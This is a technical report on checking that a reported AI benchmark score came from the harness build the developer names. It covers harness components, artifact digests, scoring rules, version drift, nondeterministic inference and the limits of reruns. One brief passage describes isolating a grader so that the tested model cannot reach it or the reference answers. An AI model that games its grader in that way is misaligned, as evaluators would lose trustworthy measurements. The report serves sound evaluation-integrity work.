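# Verifying that a reported evaluation result came from a given build of the harness

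## What an evaluation harness is and what it means for a score to come from a build

An evaluation harness is the software that gives tasks to an AI model, carries out the actions the model requests, grades the results and computes a score. When a developer announces that a new model solves some percentage of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a harness produced that percentage. The announcement may name the harness and link to its source code, but reading that code is not enough to check the percentage, because the published code may not be the code that ran.

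A build is the process that turns source code, other people's software and settings into something a machine can run. Verifying a score's origin means finding evidence about the build, the run that followed it, and the arithmetic that produced the score. This matters because the harness affects the result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, treat every agent score as the joint product of a model and a harness, and complain that developers rarely disclose the harness.

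### The parts of a harness

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, describes each part of a working harness in *SWE-bench Verified*. The benchmark of that name has 500 tasks, each of which asks the model to resolve a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects by changing the project's code. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but the harness has all the usual parts.

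A task loader reads the tasks and selects which ones to run. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. The harness then puts each task in a prompt. Epoch's prompt gives the model the issue, the repository, the available tools and a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and it forbids changes to the tests. Without that instruction, a model could rename a method for good reasons and fail, because the project's own tests grade the solution.

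The next step is the tool loop, in which the model outputs a request to run a command or edit a file, and the harness carries it out and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits its work or exceeds a limit. Epoch's limits are 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached reads, and a model that exceeds either must submit the code as it stands. The commands run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine. Epoch uses a Linux container without network access and removes the project's history after the date of the issue, because that history contains the human fix.

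The grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch's grader runs unit tests, while other harnesses compare text strings or have a second model judge the answer. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, runs its grader outside the agent's container so that the model under test cannot reach the grader or the reference answers.

Aggregation turns hundreds of verdicts into one number, and it involves choices that affect the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for writing evaluations, and Epoch's harness uses it. The institute's *Scoring Policy* works through a run of four tasks in Inspect: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash in the scoring code, and one unreadable response from the grading model. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because only the right and wrong answers enter the denominator.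 If the crash had come earlier, while the model was still working, and the `score_on_error` option was on, Inspect would grade the unfinished attempt, presumably as wrong, and accuracy would be 1/3 without any change to the code.

All these parts can fit in very little code. An example from the UK AI Security Institute defines a complete hacking exercise in about twenty lines, which set the dataset, the prompt, two tools, the number of attempts, the scorer, the sandbox and a limit of 30 messages.

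The word "harness" also has a narrower use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs tasks, records steps, grades and aggregates, from the agent harness or scaffold, which lets a model act as an agent by handling its tool calls. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) separates the two in code. The agent's developer supplies a single function that takes tasks and returns answers, and the leaderboard's software handles isolation, timeouts and metrics. Because a change in either piece can change the score, anyone verifying a score has to cover both, and "evaluation harness" in the wide sense includes both.

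### What the "binary" is when the code is Python

A binary usually means a file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from source code. Most harness code is Python, which an interpreter runs more or less as written, so a harness often has no single binary. This report therefore uses four more general terms.

A source commit is a saved state of all the files in a code repository, with an identifier that the version-control program Git computes from the contents. Citing a commit, such as `9f3c2ab` (a made-up identifier), identifies one exact version of those files. A dependency is software written by someone else that a program needs in order to run. Epoch's harness depends on Inspect, for example. When Epoch upgraded Inspect in February 2026, it raised its own benchmark version to 2.0.1, although it expected no effect on scores.

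An artifact is what a build produces and a machine runs, such as the package file that `pip install inspect-ai` downloads. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, which in practice no two different files share. SHA-256 is a common method for computing digests. The SHA-256 digest of a file that contains only the letters "abc" begins `ba7816bf`, and changing one letter gives a completely different value. Two people can therefore compare digests to tell whether they hold the same artifact, without sending it to each other.

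For a Python harness the artifact usually comes in several pieces:

- Package files, which are archives of the harness's Python code and of each dependency.
- A lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency, often with its digest. The plain install command above fetches whichever suitable release is newest that day, so without a lock file two people can start from the same commit a month apart and end up with different programs.
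- Container images, which bundle an operating system's libraries, the interpreter and the task's files. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench wrote a new harness around containers to make evaluation easier and more reliable, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. A benchmark may need many of them. In the Harbor framework, according to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, each task has its own directory with an instruction, a settings file that includes timeouts, and a recipe for the container.
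- A compiled agent client, in many recent evaluations. Epoch, for instance, also reports results with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, as the scaffold.

The client is the only piece that is a compiled binary. Anthropic publishes a SHA-256 digest of the Claude Code binary for each platform in a file that it signs, so a user can check that a download is the official release. The standard installation also updates itself in the background, and the new version takes effect the next time the program starts. Unless someone turns the updates off, an evaluation that runs for several days on such an installation could begin with one version of the client and finish with another, even though the harness's commit stays the same.

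"A given build" means one particular artifact. Where the harness runs as several pieces, each piece needs its own digest.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its model scores 64.6% on a 500-task benchmark and names a public commit of the harness. The model solved 310 tasks, failed 170 and ran out of time on 20. The code at the public commit counts timeouts as failures, which gives 310/500 = 62.0%. The program the developer actually ran excluded timeouts from the total, which gives 310/480 = 64.6%.

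The reported figure does not look odd, because 323 solved tasks out of 500 is also exactly 64.6%. A reader who has only the percentage and the size of the benchmark will think the model solved 13 more tasks than it did. Inspecting the public commit will, if anything, mislead the reader further, because the reader will find a sensible rule for timeouts there and assume that it applied.

Counting timeouts as failures is the more common rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* explains that Inspect still scores a task that hits a limit, nearly always as incorrect. *PLE* repeats a run if the model provider's service failed before the first call to the model, but gives a run zero if it ends with nothing to grade. There are also respectable precedents for dropping tasks, mostly ones that the evaluator's own machines could not run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from 2025,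 reported 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified after leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks for that reason. OpenAI listed the 23 tasks by name and said the score would be 52.1% if they counted as failures. That 2.5-point difference is almost as large as the one in the invented example, but any reader can see it and undo it. The invented developer is at fault for pointing to one rule and using another. Whether timeouts should count is a separate question, which verifying the build would not settle.

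### Four links from source code to published number

The claim "this score came from this build" consists of four links, and any one of them can break while the other three hold.

The link from source to artifact holds if the artifact was built from the named commit and the stated dependencies, with nothing added. An engineer who edits the timeout rule on a laptop, builds a container image from the edited files and forgets to commit the change has broken this link, probably without noticing. A build that picks up a newer release of some dependency breaks it too. A developer can also break it on purpose by building from a private branch and publishing the clean one, which looks much the same as an accident. An intruder on the build machine could also alter the artifact without anyone else knowing.

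Linking an artifact to a run requires showing that the program that ran was that artifact, under known settings. Container images have digests, but they also have movable labels such as "latest", and a job that requests an image by its label may start last month's version. A dishonest developer could also publish the digest of a clean image and run a different one. Settings are easy to forget because they are often set outside the code. Inspect, for example, accepts a time limit on the command line, so the same artifact could produce 20 timeouts at 15 minutes per task and none at an hour.

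For the link from run to raw outputs to hold, the saved answers, tool-use transcripts and files must be complete and must come only from that run. Outputs from different runs can be mixed by accident. When Inspect retries an interrupted evaluation, it tries to reuse the tasks that the interrupted run had already completed, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* explains. If an engineer fixes a bug in the harness between the crash and the retry, the new log will contain outputs from two versions of the program. Someone can also break these requirements deliberately, by running the benchmark five times and presenting the best run as the only one, or by replacing a few bad transcripts.

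Last, the published number has to follow from the raw outputs by the stated rule. If a colleague averages the results in a spreadsheet, the calculation may skip the 20 blank rows where the timeouts were and give 64.6%, even though the harness worked correctly. Scores can also change after a run for good reasons. Inspect has a function for correcting a grader's mistake by hand, which recomputes the totals and records the old value, the author of the edit and the reason for it. This record helps honest teams keep track of changes, but it offers little protection against a dishonest team, because "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it", as Inspect's documentation notes in a warning about opening other people's logs.

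The invented 64.6% could have come from an uncommitted edit, a stale image or a spreadsheet, by accident or by design, and the published percentage would be the same. So evidence about one link cannot replace evidence about another. For example, even a perfect record of how the developer built the container image would not show that the score came from a spreadsheet.

### The model is a separate input

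A harness could pass on all four links and still have queried a different model from the one named in the headline. The build fixes the harness's code but not the model, which the harness usually calls over the internet on a provider's servers. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, likewise defines the scaffold as all the fixed code in the agent, excluding the model's weights. *HEPTABench* (2026), a physics benchmark, lists the model, its provider, the harness, the task variant and the budgets as separate entries in the description of an evaluation.

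A digest of the harness does not identify the model that was evaluated, so the run record (the log of which artifact, model, tasks and settings produced a score) has to identify it separately. In Inspect, the person who starts the run typically names the model on the command line, and the name may not specify an exact version. One of the framework's introductory examples requests a Claude model by a name that ends in "latest", which can refer to different versions at different times. Even if the name is exact, a different model may serve the call. Inspect's pricing rules cover cases in which the provider reports that this happened, because a refusal triggered a fallback or a routing service chose a substitute. Where a model also does the grading, its identity is uncertain for the same reasons.

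### Four ways to repeat the work

People who check a score often say they "reproduced" it, but the word covers four activities. A rerun means running the same artifact again on the same tasks, with new calls to the model. Re-scoring means grading the saved outputs again without querying the model. A rebuild means making the artifact again from its source and comparing it with the published one, which in the strictest form means comparing every byte. A reimplementation means writing new harness code from the benchmark's description and using it to measure the score again.

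## How much the harness build can change a score

Evidence about a build takes work to produce, so there has to be a reason to ask for it. The argument has three premises: a score depends on both the model and the harness, harnesses with the same name can differ enough to change the score, and a reader cannot see the difference in the published number. If all three hold, a score without evidence of its build is ambiguous, because it could have come from more than one program, and those programs do not all measure the same thing.

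Harnesses can differ in their configuration (the settings a user passes in), agent scaffold, grading code, and dependencies, which here include the container images that tasks run in. A list of settings covers the configuration and perhaps the scaffold's name, but it may not show what the grading code does or which libraries an image contains. It therefore matters which of these four an experiment varied.

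### Same model, different harness

Changing the agent scaffold produces some of the largest gaps in scores. Zhang and colleagues collect several examples, the most dramatic from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran the same models on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified under two scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the leaderboard's own generalist agent. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was almost 48 points. Epoch AI, which they also cite, found a smaller effect on SWE-bench Verified, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of their other examples come from vendors' own pages and deserve less weight.

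Public scores like these reflect many differences between runs, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to three models under three harnesses. They ran each combination twice, with the same step limit and containers. The minimal harness did not retry failed tool calls or compress long transcripts. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked the model's work at each step and could roll back to an earlier state. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

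| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, changing the harness moves a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under a fixed harness moves it by 2.5 to 5. The variance across harnesses, averaged over the models, is 7.8 times the variance across models, averaged over the harnesses. That ratio is high in large part because the study used models that sat close together on a public leaderboard, which keeps the variance between models small, and harnesses that were made to differ on purpose. The study also counts six rank reversals out of nine possible, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200, which ordinary variation between runs could erase.

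Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks as Software*, however, that the creators of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks, found that the harness matters less on average than the model. The paper's own experiments show that part of a scaffold's advantage can be speed. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold. At 32 times that limit, the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. More than half of all failed attempts at the standard limit ended in a timeout, so a rule about timeouts like the one in the invented example could change these scores substantially.

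On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, changing the scaffold can affect a score more than switching between leading models. On the Morph leaderboard, a public ranking that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with the standardised SEAL scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models under SEAL.

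A single setting can change a score as much as a new scaffold can. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions on ten models. One of them, RedSage-Bench, uses a newline as its stop sequence, a string that ends the model's output when it appears. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning contains a newline, so the harness cut the model off before it had answered and graded an empty response. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish, gave it enough tokens to do so and removed the reasoning before grading, the score rose by 85.9 points.

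That failure affected one model in ten, and the largest changes in this audit were not typical. Using different rules to extract the answer from a model's output changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3. Switching between grading generated text and comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option changed scores by up to 40.9 points, with a median of 2.8. Small changes still matter when models have similar scores. When Berriche and colleagues ran everything through one standardised harness, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

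In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found similar instability on five alignment-related benchmarks. They varied the prompt template, the sampling method, the number of worked examples and the scoring method for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, they could produce all six rankings of the three models. The result may not carry over to larger models. In a narrower test with 32- and 34-billion-parameter versions of two of the models, the spread nearly vanished on three of the benchmarks, including XSTest, but stayed large on TruthfulQA and on BBQ, which tests social bias.

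So the first premise holds even if the multiplier of 7.8 is unreliable. But a reader who knows the harness and its settings can allow for most of these gaps. The case for checking builds depends more on whether scores still differ between builds when the harness name and settings stay the same.

### Same name, different program

Li and colleagues ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages, lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect. They configured each with the same numerical precision and random seed, 300 questions, no worked examples and no random sampling. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a spread of 21.7 points. On BBQ, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a difference of 22.7 points.

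Li and colleagues warn against reading this as the effect of the package alone, because the packages score different objects. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, HELM joins the text before ranking the candidates, and Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The three packages may also have drawn different sets of 300 questions. The experiment does support the conclusion that "TruthfulQA, zero examples, greedy decoding" describes several measurements, and that the remaining details are set in package code that users don't normally touch.

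The FLARE benchmark gives a cleaner comparison of grading code, because the model's outputs stay fixed. FLARE is a set of financial tasks whose harness began as a fork of lm-evaluation-harness, a copy that other people developed separately. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) compares how the fork and its parent extract a label from a model's answer. FLARE returns the first label in its list of allowed labels that occurs anywhere in the answer, while the parent returns the label that occurs earliest in the answer. If the list is "rise, fall" and a model writes that the price will fall before it can rise, FLARE returns "rise" and the parent returns "fall".

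The two rules differed by up to 42.16 percentage points of accuracy on identical outputs. On Financial PhraseBank, a task about the sentiment of financial news, always guessing the most common label would score 59.48%. Four of the seven models that Cao and colleagues tested score below that under one program's rule and above it under a related program's rule.

Cao and colleagues also show how to bound the damage without knowing which rule ran. For each output, collect the labels that appear in it, and consider any rule that picks one of those labels whenever there is at least one. Where only one label appears, all such rules agree. Two rules A and B can therefore disagree only on outputs with two or more labels, and if M is the fraction of such outputs, then

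|accuracy of A − accuracy of B| ≤ M.

The exact range of possible accuracy is narrower. Its low end counts only the outputs where the correct label is the only label present, and its high end counts every output that contains the correct label. In 10 of the 46 combinations of model, task and prompt style checked, the two ends were equal, so the choice of rule could not change the score. In four of those ten, the outputs contained almost no labels, so those cases offer little reassurance.

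The bound also does not cover some software in actual use. If the current lm-evaluation-harness filter finds no label, it can fall back on a bare letter. The prompts of one FLARE task, German credit, contain feature codes such as A11, so an output that only repeats the input can count as the answer A. The fallback supplied a label for 673 outputs that contained none.

The closest evidence to a comparison of two builds of one harness comes from Li and colleagues, who had already run all 612 combinations in their study when a code review revealed eight bugs in their harness. They fixed the bugs, reran everything and kept both sets of results, so each combination has one score from version 2.2 and one from version 3.0 under the same nominal settings. The average shifts were small, but the largest single change was 50.6 points. On average, scores fell about one point for Mistral and less than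 that for Qwen, and rose 3.5 points for Yi.

One bug accounts for most of the large changes. The harness limited prompts to 2,048 tokens, and prompts with several worked examples could exceed that. Version 2.2 cut the excess from the end, which removed the question, and the harness still graded the model's output. Version 3.0 cuts from the beginning, so it loses an example or two instead. A table of settings would list the same template, number of examples and scoring method for both versions.

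### Changes between versions, and changes nobody intended

Terminal-Bench shows how much scores can differ between two versions of a benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues audited version 2.0 and revised 28 of its 89 tasks, although people had reviewed and tested those tasks before release. The revisions went into version 2.1 and changed instructions, containers, tests, reference solutions and resource limits, but not the agent scaffolds. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, individual scores moved by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions by up to three places, mostly because some of the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The overall order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The version therefore matters little to a reader who wants to know roughly which agents are good, but it matters when comparing two neighbouring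 agents that were run on different versions.

Twelve of the 28 tasks had a problem because they depended on package versions, public web services or web pages that changed after the release. An unchanged recipe can therefore build a different container a few months later, as can happen with a harness that lacks a lock file.

This kind of accident can also raise a score. In a task called overfull-hbox, a broken build of the environment left the grader without its reference data, and it accepted answers that it should have rejected. Agents passed 53.3% of their attempts on version 2.0 and 36.7% on version 2.1. Because this is one task in 89, the effect on an average score is about 0.2 points. Earlier, engineers at the AI company Z.ai had changed the containers of all 89 tasks so that Claude Code would run properly in them, for instance by installing a system package whose absence crashed the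 agent. Buchanan and colleagues relay Z.ai's report that these environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

For *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the public issue reports of 57 evaluation harnesses. They labelled a sample by hand and used a language model to sort the rest, which left 16,560 reports about running evaluations. Incompatible environments and broken external dependencies account for 36.2% of the reports about installing and setting up a harness, and about 13% of reports across all stages. Another 8.3% of all reports, or roughly 1,370, concern code that runs without raising an error but computes the wrong result.

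These percentages count reports, including feature requests and questions, not changed scores. Many installation problems stop the harness from running at all, so they don't affect published results. But silent errors are probably under-represented, because people report only what they notice. Only 12 of the 57 harnesses support installation from a container image, which may matter more for build evidence than the percentages do. Users of the other 45 assemble the environment themselves from source code or packages, so each user may end up with a slightly different artifact.

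### What the published number gives away

The third premise is that a reader cannot tell from a score which program produced it. This is true in most of the cases above. For example, a TruthfulQA score of 46%, 62% or 68% would not look surprising on its own. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary software tests pass or fail, while a fault in an evaluation harness can appear as a small shift in an average. They also found that only 8.8% of the harnesses can raise an alert when a score drops between runs.

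Some harness faults do not change the score. Version 2.2 of Li and colleagues' harness reversed the direction of the stereotype on 84% of the items in CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of social bias. The main score did not change because it measured only the size of the bias.

Some wrong scores can be recognized from their value. Cao and colleagues looked at 34 published scores for FLARE's HEADLINES task, whose grader accepts the answer "Yes" only if the output matches it byte for byte. Nine of the 34 equal, to four decimal places, the value that the grader returns when no output matches. Only someone who has the grading code and thinks to work out the score for total failure would notice this. An ordinary wrong score, such as the invented developer's 64.6%, can't be recognized this way.

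### Would disclosing the settings be enough?

One could object that these differences call for better disclosure, not evidence about builds. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" on which a developer lists the tools, context limits, retry rules, checks and other features of the harness. Li and colleagues propose a similar card for a benchmark's configuration. If developers filled these in, a reader could account for the scaffold gaps on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and for the effect of the newline in RedSage-Bench. Disclosure takes little effort and would keep most of the large gaps in this section from confusing readers.

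The card would not remove all of the differences in scores. Settings that matched on paper still gave a spread of 22 points across three packages, and Li and colleagues conclude that disclosing a configuration is not enough on its own to reproduce a score. Scores also differed between two versions of their own harness. The card should therefore name the version too, but a version number is often less exact than it looks. Li and colleagues list minimum versions of the libraries behind their results, such as `torch>=2.1`, which many different environments satisfy, though they promise a full lock file with their release.

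A card can also differ from the code it describes. When Berriche and colleagues audited their eight benchmarks, they had to reconstruct the documented procedure and the released code separately and record where the two differed. The developer in the invented example could fill in every field honestly, state that timeouts count as failures because the public commit treats them that way, and still publish 64.6%. Disclosure records what the developer believes or wants to claim about the harness, and build evidence is a way to check it.

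### How much of this concerns builds?

A more serious objection, and a correct one, is that most of these gaps come from deliberate choices. In the strict sense, a build problem means that the artifact that ran is not the one that the named source and dependencies should have produced. The scaffold comparisons (such as Claude Opus 4.5 under SEAL and under Claude Code), the configuration grids and the comparison of packages (such as TruthfulQA in HELM and in Inspect) involve no such mismatch.

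There is little evidence on how much the harness build can change a score. Versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Li and colleagues' harness come from different source code, so they only show how far off a score could be if one version were mistaken for the other. The Terminal-Bench containers are more direct evidence, because unchanged recipes stopped producing the environment their creators had intended, and in the overfull-hbox task a broken build inflated the pass rate. None of these studies compared scores from two builds of the same commit or found a developer whose published score came from a different build than the one named. How often that happens is unknown, and these studies give no basis for an estimate.

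The argument for build evidence still holds in a weaker form. It requires only that ordinary code differences can change a score unnoticed, even if wrong builds are uncommon, and the FLARE rules and the truncated prompts establish that. A deliberate difference is also harmless only if the score is labeled correctly. Both FLARE rules are defensible, and Cao and colleagues do not call either one a mistake. But if someone runs the fork and cites the parent, the same difference of up to 42 points becomes an error that a reader will not find by inspecting the cited code.

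## What a repeated run shows and what it cannot show

The simplest way to check a reported score is to run the evaluation again and compare the scores. A match is reassuring, but a program that leaves timeouts out of the total will leave them out again and can produce the same score. A repeated run can therefore reveal some faults in a score, but usually not that it came from the wrong build.

### Determinism, repeatability and replication

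A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A measurement is repeatable if running the same artifact again with the same settings gives results that agree within a stated margin. In a replication, someone measures the same thing from scratch, usually with their own code, to find out whether the original result holds. The meanings of "repeatable" and "replication" vary between fields.

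A rerun tests repeatability, whereas a reimplementation attempts replication. A single mismatch between reruns shows that some part of the system is not deterministic or has changed, but no number of matches can prove that the system is deterministic. A measurement can be repeatable without being deterministic. If a harness gives scores between 64% and 65% every time, its results are repeatable to within a percentage point, even if no two runs produce the same transcripts.

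Whether a system counts as deterministic depends on what counts as its input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains this for servers that run language models. If all its users repeat exactly the same requests, such a server returns exactly the same answers. But each user controls only their own requests, and other users' requests can affect the answer. The operator could therefore call the server deterministic even though a user who sends the same question twice may get two different answers.

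### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. This sampling is the most familiar reason why answers differ between runs. An evaluator can control it by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, because the software always takes the most probable token.

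In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

These differences start with rounding. Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, the result is 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

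The order of addition changes because of batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the routines that run on its graphics processors (GPUs) divide up a sum differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone, two parts of the processor add two numbers each and then combine the results, as in (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each part takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each row from left to right, as in ((a + b) + c) + d. So one user's result can depend on how busy the server is.

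Thinking Machines argues that it is mostly wrong to explain differences between repeated runs, as many people do, by the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel cores may finish. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and the results were identical to the last bit. The operations that a language model uses to produce text also don't depend on which core finishes first.

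Rounding differences rarely change the most probable token, but one change can alter the rest of an answer. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again with many requests sharing the server. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most differed again almost immediately, because the model continues from the text it has already written. The effect could be larger in an agent evaluation, where a changed token might produce a different command and lead to different files and error messages.

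These differences can affect scores. Zhao, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study of hosted models that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst outcomes available across runs that should have been deterministic. That is the largest gap, so it is weak evidence about the usual variation.

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, so a rerun a few months later may query a different model. Even with the same weights, a calculation that repeats exactly on one machine may give a different value on another GPU or software version.

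### What deterministic inference has achieved

Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Thinking Machines made inference deterministic by replacing the routines that change their order of addition with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Making a server deterministic slows it down. In a test on one GPU, an ordinary server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since adopted batch-invariant routines. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large offline jobs. The slowdown was greater when only some requests needed determinism. With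 11 requests running together, making one of them deterministic cut throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because the whole batch then used the slower routines.

LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, avoids most of this slowdown by checking the text after producing it. It generates tokens with the usual fast routines, then recalculates them in blocks of a fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system discards everything from that point and continues from the corrected token. In the test with 11 requests, it reached 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be deterministic, it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads, although Gond and colleagues tested only one small model.

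CoRun keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt alone and then fills every later batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, such as 256. On three large models, this gave 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which can reduce ordinary throughput by up to 74%. CoRun works best with many requests at once, as in a benchmark run, because a batch with one real request and 255 dummies wastes most of the computation.

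Zhao, Yang and colleagues support CoRun's guarantee with a proof and a short test. They ran 32 prompts per model, each first alone and then in a batch of 32, and every answer matched. The answers were at most eight tokens long, which may be too few for a difference to appear in the text, since the Feynman answers did not diverge until token 103. But the test also compared the exact probability of each chosen token, which can reveal a rounding difference long before the text changes.

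This work largely solves the problem for evaluators who run an open model on their own machines. CoRun's guarantee holds only when the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs are all the same, so an outsider with different GPUs could still get different answers. For a hosted model, the provider would have to offer a deterministic mode, but Gond and colleagues write that deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification.

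### Why a matching rerun is no evidence of the build

In the invented example, the developer's program leaves timeouts out of the total. Rerunning this altered program would not reveal the change, even if the model's outputs were fixed, including which tasks time out. The program would calculate 310/480 = 64.6% every time.

The likelihood ratio is one way to measure how much a result should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the result if a claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is. Here the claim is that the score came from a build of the public commit, and the rival is that it came from the altered build.

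If the claim is true, the public program must have counted 323 solved tasks out of 500 to report 64.6%. With fixed outputs it will count 323 again, so a match is certain. If the rival is true, the altered program will repeat 310/480, and a match is certain again. Therefore

likelihood ratio = P(match | claimed build) / P(match | altered build) = 1/1 = 1.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing the result are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. The ratio is 1, so a match leaves the odds unchanged. A reader who thought there was a one in twenty chance of an altered build should still think so. Ten matches don't help either, because their combined ratio is 1¹⁰ = 1.

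The conclusion barely changes if the model's outputs vary. New scores would then scatter around 64.6% for both the claimed build and the altered one. If every task attempt is independent, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points for the claimed build and 2.2 for the altered one, so the two distributions are too similar to tell apart from a single rerun. Having someone else do the rerun makes no difference if they run the same artifact. If the developer gives an outsider the altered container image, the outsider will also confirm 64.6%.

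### What a matching rerun does establish

A rerun fails to distinguish between two explanations only when both predict the same result. It can reveal faults that affected the first run but are unlikely to recur in the same way. A corrupted file, a crash that mixed two runs' outputs or an agent client that updated itself halfway through would probably give a different score the second time. If the outputs are otherwise fixed, matching scores make it much less likely that such an accident affected the first run.

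A rerun can also expose some errors made after the first run. If the public program was correct and the 64.6% came from a spreadsheet that skipped the blank rows, the program's own total in a fixed-output rerun will be 62.0%. The person checking will see the mismatch only if they use that total rather than paste the results into the same spreadsheet.

Fresh runs can also give some evidence of selection. Suppose a developer runs a 500-task benchmark five times and publishes the best score. If the attempts are independent and the success rate is near 62%, the published score will on average be about 2.5 points above the true rate, so a new run will tend to score lower. That gap is nearly as large as the gap from the altered timeout rule, so a lower score on a rerun would not show which of the two had happened.

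Matching reruns mainly show that a result is stable, and a few of them are only weak evidence of that. If *n* independent reruns all match, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a mismatch is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For three matching reruns this limit is 63%, so they are compatible with a program that gives a different result half the time. It takes 99 matching reruns to bring the limit below 3%.

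Repeating a run, however many times, may not reveal a mistake in its settings. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) describe a small comparison of two agent set-ups at temperature zero, which they repeated with seeds configured as 41 and 42. The repeats matched exactly, but none of the 36 requests they retained for each set-up contained the seed, and two further model calls per set-up lacked request details. The retained requests therefore give no sign that the model received either seed, although a reader of the configuration would assume that the experiment had tried both.

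The exact match could not have revealed that the seed was missing from the requests. A seed should have no effect at temperature zero, so the repeats would probably have matched with or without it. The omission was visible only in the saved requests. Singh and Srinivasa therefore claim that the result is repeatable, but they do not claim to have run trials with distinct seeds or made independent observations. They add that the model's reported identity was the same each time, which does not verify the weights the provider used.

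### When an outsider runs the public source

An outsider can learn more by building their own copy of the harness from the public source code and testing the same model than by rerunning the developer's artifact. If the developer used that source, the two scores should agree apart from random variation. If the developer used the altered program, the outsider's scores should centre on 62.0%, not 64.6%.

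This moves the likelihood ratio only slightly away from 1 when each side has a single run. If the outsider scores exactly 62.0%, the result favours the altered build by only about 1.4 to 1, because two honest runs of 500 tasks can easily differ by 2.6 points.

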